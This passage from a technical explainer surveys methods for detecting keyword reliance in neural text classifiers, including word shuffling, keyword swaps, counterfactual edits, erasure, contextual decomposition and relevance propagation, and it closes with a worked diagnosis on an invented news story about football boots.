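where a is the percentage accuracy after shuffling. The score is 0 if shuffling has no effect and 1 if accuracy falls to chance. It was 0.99 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, 0.49 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.34 for spotting duplicate questions. Film-review sentiment was among the two least sensitive of the six tasks. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, keeping pairs of neighbouring words together lowered the score from 0.49 to 0.36, and keeping triples together lowered it to 0.30. Comparing these versions can show whether a classifier uses short phrases such as "football boots".

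In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) report that for 98.7 percent of the sentence pairs in MNLI, at least one reordering still led to the correct label. This is a lenient standard, since random guessing among three labels would be right at least once in ten tries 98.3 percent of the time. Their broader finding, that models largely keep the same labels after shuffling, is better evidence.

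Shuffling tests whether a classifier uses word order, which is only one part of context. Even a label that never changes is not a sign of keyword reliance, because the shuffled boot story still contains "profit", "forecast" and "shares", and a classifier could weigh all of them sensibly without using their order. Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, found that the words of an English sentence can rarely be rearranged to carry substantially different information.

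### Swapped keywords

A swap test replaces a keyword with one typical of another class. For example, changing "football boots" to "army boots" in a Business article doesn't change the correct label, but "army" is typical of World news. If the classifier's output changes from Sports to World, its prediction depends on the keyword.

Programs can make such swaps. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) describes a method by Wang and Culotta that finds the words responsible for a review's sentiment and replaces them with antonyms. They used the altered reviews as extra training data, but the same edits can serve as a test. Topic words such as "football" don't have antonyms, so testing a topic classifier this way requires a list of replacements that fit each sentence.

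The test works only on documents whose correct label stays the same after the swap, which excludes those where the keyword is necessary for the label. It also needs several replacement words, because each one adds its own evidence.

### Edits that change the right answer

The reverse approach keeps the keyword and edits the context until the correct label changes. For example, "The football club won its last match on Tuesday" is a sports story, while "The football club issued new shares on Tuesday" is a business story. A classifier that relies on the word "football" labels both as Sports.

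Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowdworkers revise about 2,500 IMDB reviews to reverse their sentiment without making unnecessary changes. A BiLSTM with max pooling, trained on 1,707 of the originals, classified 79.3 percent of the original test reviews correctly but only 55.7 percent of the revised ones. BERT's accuracy fell much less, from 87.4 to 82.2 percent.

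The BiLSTM responded to some of the edits, even though its accuracy on the revised reviews was close to 50 percent. The right answer changed in every pair, so a network that gave both versions the same label would have scored 100 − 79.3 = 20.7 percent on the revised reviews. The BiLSTM scored 55.7 percent, so it must have changed its label for at least 35 percent of the pairs. Reporting both of its labels for each pair would show directly how often its label changed.

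Another of their experiments tested a network that could rely only on unchanged text. They trained a BiLSTM on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to MNLI, but gave it only the second sentence of each pair. It scored 69.0 percent on the original pairs. When editors rewrote the first sentence so that the label changed, the network's input stayed the same and its accuracy fell to 15.4 percent. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.6 percent.

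Kaushik and colleagues also ran a version of the context-only test. They removed the passages that editors had changed in the training reviews, trained new classifiers on the remaining text, and tested them on complete reviews. The BiLSTM reached 60.2 percent, so text that the editors considered neutral still gave weak clues to the label. In linear models, for instance, "romantic" counted toward a positive label and "horror" toward a negative one. Because the researchers trained new networks, this result does not show how much the original BiLSTM used such clues.

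The revised reviews test keyword reliance imperfectly, because editors often changed the sentiment words. The words they removed most often from positive reviews include "great", "good" and "love". After training on both original and revised reviews, a naive Bayes classifier, which ignores word order, reached 86.1 percent accuracy on the originals and 91.2 percent on the revisions. A classifier can therefore pass the test by learning better keywords. A stricter test would use only edits that leave the keyword in place, such as changing "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic".

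People also disagree about which edits are necessary. When two workers revised the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by 25.5 percent on average, and by only 16.2 percent for the longest reviews. BERT distinguished original from revised reviews 77.3 percent of the time, so part of the BiLSTM's drop may come from the editors' style.

### Erasing one word at a time

The edits so far require a suspect. Erasure can search for one by removing each word in turn. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measured how much the loss on the correct class changes:

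I(w) = (1/N) Σ_e [L_e(without w) − L_e] / L_e

Here L_e is −ln p for text e, where p is the probability of the correct class, and N is the number of texts that contain the word w. The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, but its published scores fit this version. The score is positive when the word helps the network and negative when the network does better without it.

The negative scores are a direct way to find keyword errors. The researchers trained a BiLSTM to sort film-review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The lowest score, −0.90, was for "revelatory" in the negative sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Removing the word cut the loss by 90 percent, enough to raise a 10 percent probability for the correct class to 79 percent. "Skip" scored −0.83 in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", which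 is praise.

Li and colleagues noticed several patterns in these errors. Some sentiment words described the plot rather than the film's quality. Others were ironic, came before or after a "but", or referred to something that did not happen, as in "i should be enjoying this". In all these cases the network gave a word its usual meaning where the context required another. These are the most extreme examples, though, so they don't show how many of the network's errors have this cause.

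Dividing by L_e also makes scores hard to compare. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 scores 9.5, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.2 scores only 1.3. Using the difference between class scores before and after erasure, without dividing, avoids this.

Erasing one word at a time misses redundant keywords, so the researchers also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. Checking every combination would take too long, so they trained a second model to choose the words. It received a reward of 1/k for changing the label by removing k words, minus a penalty for scattered deletions. On hotel reviews, a BiLSTM's rating took more deletions to change than the rating from a network with attention, and the deletions sometimes included passages about aspects of the hotel other than the one being rated. The search is approximate, so a smaller set may exist. A very small set suggests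 keyword reliance, but the words might also matter only in combination.

### Splitting a score between a phrase and its context

Contextual decomposition separates a word's own effect from its effect in combination. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, designed it for LSTMs that classify from the last hidden state. For any chosen phrase, they split that state into two parts:

h_T = β_T + γ_T, so the class scores are W h_T = W β_T + W γ_T

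β_T comes from the phrase alone, and γ_T contains everything that involves other words. The phrase's score is W β_T.

The split starts at the first word and continues through every step of the LSTM. It has to deal with two obstacles, the curved functions such as tanh and the products of gates with other values. For a tanh with two inputs, the method gives y₁ its average effect over both orders in which the inputs could arrive:

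L(y₁) = ½ [tanh(y₁) + tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

If the phrase contributes 2 and the rest contributes −1, the phrase gets 1.24 and the rest gets −0.48. These add up to 0.76, which is tanh(1).

The method splits a product by multiplying out the brackets. Suppose the phrase contributes 0.6 to an input gate and the rest of the text contributes 0.2, while their contributions to the new content are 0.5 and −0.3. The product is (0.6 + 0.2) × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.16. The term from the phrase alone, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, goes into β. The other three terms, −0.18, 0.10 and −0.06, go into γ because each involves the rest of the text.

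Comparing phrase scores then measures how words interact. For "isn't a bad film", the interaction is

score("isn't a bad film") − score("isn't") − score("a bad film")

If the invented positive-class scores are 1.2 for the whole phrase and −0.4 and −1.5 for its two parts, the interaction is 3.1. Each part is negative separately, and the whole is positive only because the network combines them. For the boot story, one would calculate the same difference for "football boots" and for longer phrases such as "maker of football boots". A large Sports score for "football" with interactions near zero would mean that the network uses the word alone. A strongly negative interaction would mean that it discounts "football" in this context.

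Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on an LSTM with 87.2 percent accuracy on film-review sentences. The method gave clearly different interaction scores to negations that made a phrase positive and those that made it negative. Erasure, which can also measure interactions, gave the two groups scores that overlapped around zero. In the phrase "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The four other methods they tried rated "favorite" as neutral or negative.

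*LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that the method only approximates the split between a phrase's own credit and the credit due to its interactions, a distinction that a keyword diagnosis needs. The method also does not decompose the output gate, so other words can still affect the score assigned to the phrase alone. It would need to be adapted for a BiLSTM with max pooling or attention.

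### Tracing the score back to the words

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from a class score and passes it back through the network until every point has reached a word. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, extended it to LSTMs. Where a value z_j is a weighted sum of inputs z_i, each input receives a share of the relevance R_j in proportion to what it contributed:

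R_i = Σ_j [z_i w_ij / (z_j + ε sign(z_j))] R_j

The small number ε prevents division by zero. When the network multiplies a value by a gate, the value receives all the relevance.

Relevance propagation traces a score further back than a map of hidden states does. In the headline "Football profits fall", the state at "Football" added 2.7 points to the Sports score through a coordinate of 0.9. Suppose that 0.3 of this coordinate came from the word itself and 0.6 from the neighbouring state at "profits". Relevance propagation would then assign 0.9 points to the word "Football" and 1.8 to the state at "profits".

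The rule for gates is a possible weakness, because context can act through gates. If the words "maker of" made a gate close on "football", those two words would receive no relevance through that gate. Arras and colleagues reply that the gate has already had its effect, because a nearly closed gate lets little of the value through, so little relevance flows back.

Arras, Osman and colleagues later compared explanation methods in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), beginning with a task that has a known answer. They trained 50 tiny LSTMs to subtract one number in a sequence from another and ignore the rest, so a good method should give all the relevance to those two numbers. They then deleted up to three words per sentence from film reviews classified by a five-class BiLSTM. In correctly classified sentences, they started with the words that most supported the correct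 class. In misclassified sentences, they started with the words that most opposed it. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy on a scale where random deletion is 0 and deletion guided by erasure is 100.

| Method | Share of relevance on the two numbers (%) | Effect in correct sentences | Effect in misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | Not reported | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient times word vector | 98.3 | 66 | 31 |
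| Erasure, change in class score | 25.4 | 96 | 50 |
| Erasure, change in probability | Not applicable | 100 | 100 |
| Contextual decomposition | 49.4 | 92 | 36 |
| Relevance propagation | 99.3 | 97 | 49 |

Relevance propagation did well on both addition and subtraction. Erasure and contextual decomposition were nearly perfect on addition, which doesn't depend on order, but failed on subtraction. Erasure probably failed because the networks had never seen a sequence with one of the two numbers missing. Contextual decomposition may have failed because its approximation is poor when gates are almost fully open or closed. These two methods may therefore be least reliable where a network uses its context most.

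For misclassified sentences, erasure measured by probability was about twice as effective as relevance propagation at finding the harmful words. Erasure has an unfair advantage here because the test also consists of deleting words. But it is still the natural first step for a developer who wants to know which word to remove to correct an error, since that is what the test measures.

The same study shows how to check a map with edited sentences. The BiLSTM misclassified the positive phrase "it never fails to engage us", and relevance propagation suggested that it had ignored "never". Yet it classified "never engages us" as negative, so it could use the word. Arras and colleagues suspect that the strong effect of "fails" overshadowed "never". The network also rated "neither a must-see film" as negative but "never a must-see film" as very positive. Its use of context depended on the negation,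 so one edited sentence is not enough for a diagnosis.

In 2021, Madsen and colleagues ran masking experiments on eight datasets, using models that included LSTMs with attention. They found that the faithfulness of importance measures depends on both the model and the task, so a method that works for film reviews may need a new check before use on news.

### A trained explainer

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate network to produce the word scores. It collects explanations from existing methods, discards near-duplicates and those that score badly on ten measures of faithfulness, and trains a transformer to imitate the rest. It also trains the transformer to make the scores in any group of words add up to the effect of removing that group.

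On an LSTM trained on IMDB, the explainer had the best average rank of nine methods over the ten measures, at 2.3, compared with 3.3 for integrated gradients. On an LSTM trained on AG News, it tied at 2.9 with erasure and Gradient SHAP, a method that averages gradients over several comparison inputs. It took 1.2 milliseconds per news story, compared with 61.7 for erasure, which would help when screening thousands of documents.

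The ranking is not independent evidence, because Guo and colleagues used the same ten measures to select the training explanations. Average ranks also hide weaker results. On the AG News LSTM, removing words in the order chosen by erasure lowered the model's confidence faster than removing them in the order chosen by the trained explainer. LIME used only 10 altered copies of each text, compared with 3,000 in the planted-shortcut tests. Once trained, the explainer no longer uses the classifier, so its scores for an unusual document are predictions that need checking. It gives one score per word, so it cannot show whether "football" matters alone or only with "boots".

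### A worked diagnosis

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, both label the boot story Sports with a probability of 0.72. Both have an attention layer, and both give "football" three quarters of the attention, so their heat maps look the same. The developer suspects a keyword shortcut and runs each classifier on four texts:

- Full text: the original story.
- Keyword only: "The page mentions football."
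- Context only: the story with "winter boots" in place of "football boots".
- Swapped keyword: the story with "army boots".

The test replaces the keyword with ordinary words rather than a strange placeholder. The table gives invented probabilities for Sports, Business, Sci/Tech and World, in that order.

| Text | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.72, 0.20, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.72, 0.20, 0.05, 0.03 |
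| Keyword only | 0.88, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.34, 0.24, 0.21, 0.21 |
| Context only | 0.10, 0.80, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.69, 0.23, 0.05, 0.03 |
| Swapped keyword | 0.06, 0.36, 0.04, 0.54 | 0.66, 0.23, 0.04, 0.07 |

Classifier A shows the pattern of keyword reliance. It correctly labels the story Business with "winter" but switches to World with "army", even though the story is still about a profit warning. For the word "football" and the class Sports, sufficiency is 0.72 − 0.88 = −0.16 and comprehensiveness is 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62.

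The developer still has to check whether A uses "football" alone or the phrase "football boots". The difference between the Sports and Business scores equals ln(p_Sports / p_Business). It is 1.28 for the full text and −2.08 when "winter" replaces "football", so "football" adds 3.36 in the business story. If A gives all four classes equal probability for "The page mentions winter.", the difference for that sentence is 0, compared with 3.09 for "The page mentions football." The word then adds almost as much in a neutral sentence as in the story, as expected if A relies on the word alone.

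The results for classifier B refute the diagnosis that "football" alone caused the error. Replacing the word lowers the probability of Sports only from 0.72 to 0.69 (a comprehensiveness of 0.03), and the word by itself gives Sports only 0.34 (a sufficiency of 0.38). The state at "football" receives most of the attention, but it must carry information from other words. The developer should next replace those words one at a time, beginning with "boots", since B may rely on a different keyword. If no single replacement lowers the probability of Sports below, say, 0.60, no one word explains the error.

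A third classifier might match A on the full text and with "winter" but match B on the neutral sentence. Its prediction would depend on "football" together with something else in the story. The developer could look for that other element by changing "boots" or "maker", or by using contextual decomposition to measure interactions.

### From one document to all the errors

To find out how many of a classifier's errors come from keywords, the developer first erases words from one set of documents and lists those whose erasure corrects errors. The developer should then use this fixed list to count keyword errors in a different set. Some erasures will have corrected errors in the first set only by chance, so counting there would inflate the result.

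The next step is to collect every misclassified document that contains a keyword of the wrongly chosen class, and to try replacing the keyword with each of several words that leave the correct label unchanged. A simple rule would count an error as keyword-driven if most of the replacements correct it. Replacing matched random words in the same way shows how many errors to expect to meet this rule by chance.

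Suppose the classifier makes 600 errors, 240 of them in documents with a keyword of the wrong class, and replacing the keyword corrects 72 more of these 240 than replacing a matched word does. Those 72 are 30 percent of the errors in documents with such a keyword and 12 percent of all errors. Both percentages belong in the report, because the first alone would overstate the problem. The other 360 errors may have different causes, or the keyword list may be incomplete.

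The same replacements in correctly classified documents show how much accuracy the classifier would lose if the developer removed the keyword's influence altogether.

For each common keyword, the developer can then measure how many points it adds in many different contexts, as in the worked example. If "football" adds between 2.9 and 3.5 points to Sports in both 50 match reports and 50 business stories, the classifier is hardly adjusting for context. If the word adds about 3 points in the match reports but only 0.5 in the business stories, the classifier does use context, and any remaining errors need another explanation.

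Finally, people can rewrite a random sample of documents so that the keyword stays but the correct label changes. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per revised review, and each took about five minutes. At that rate, two independent revisions of 200 documents would cost $260, and comparing them would show how much the result depends on the editor.
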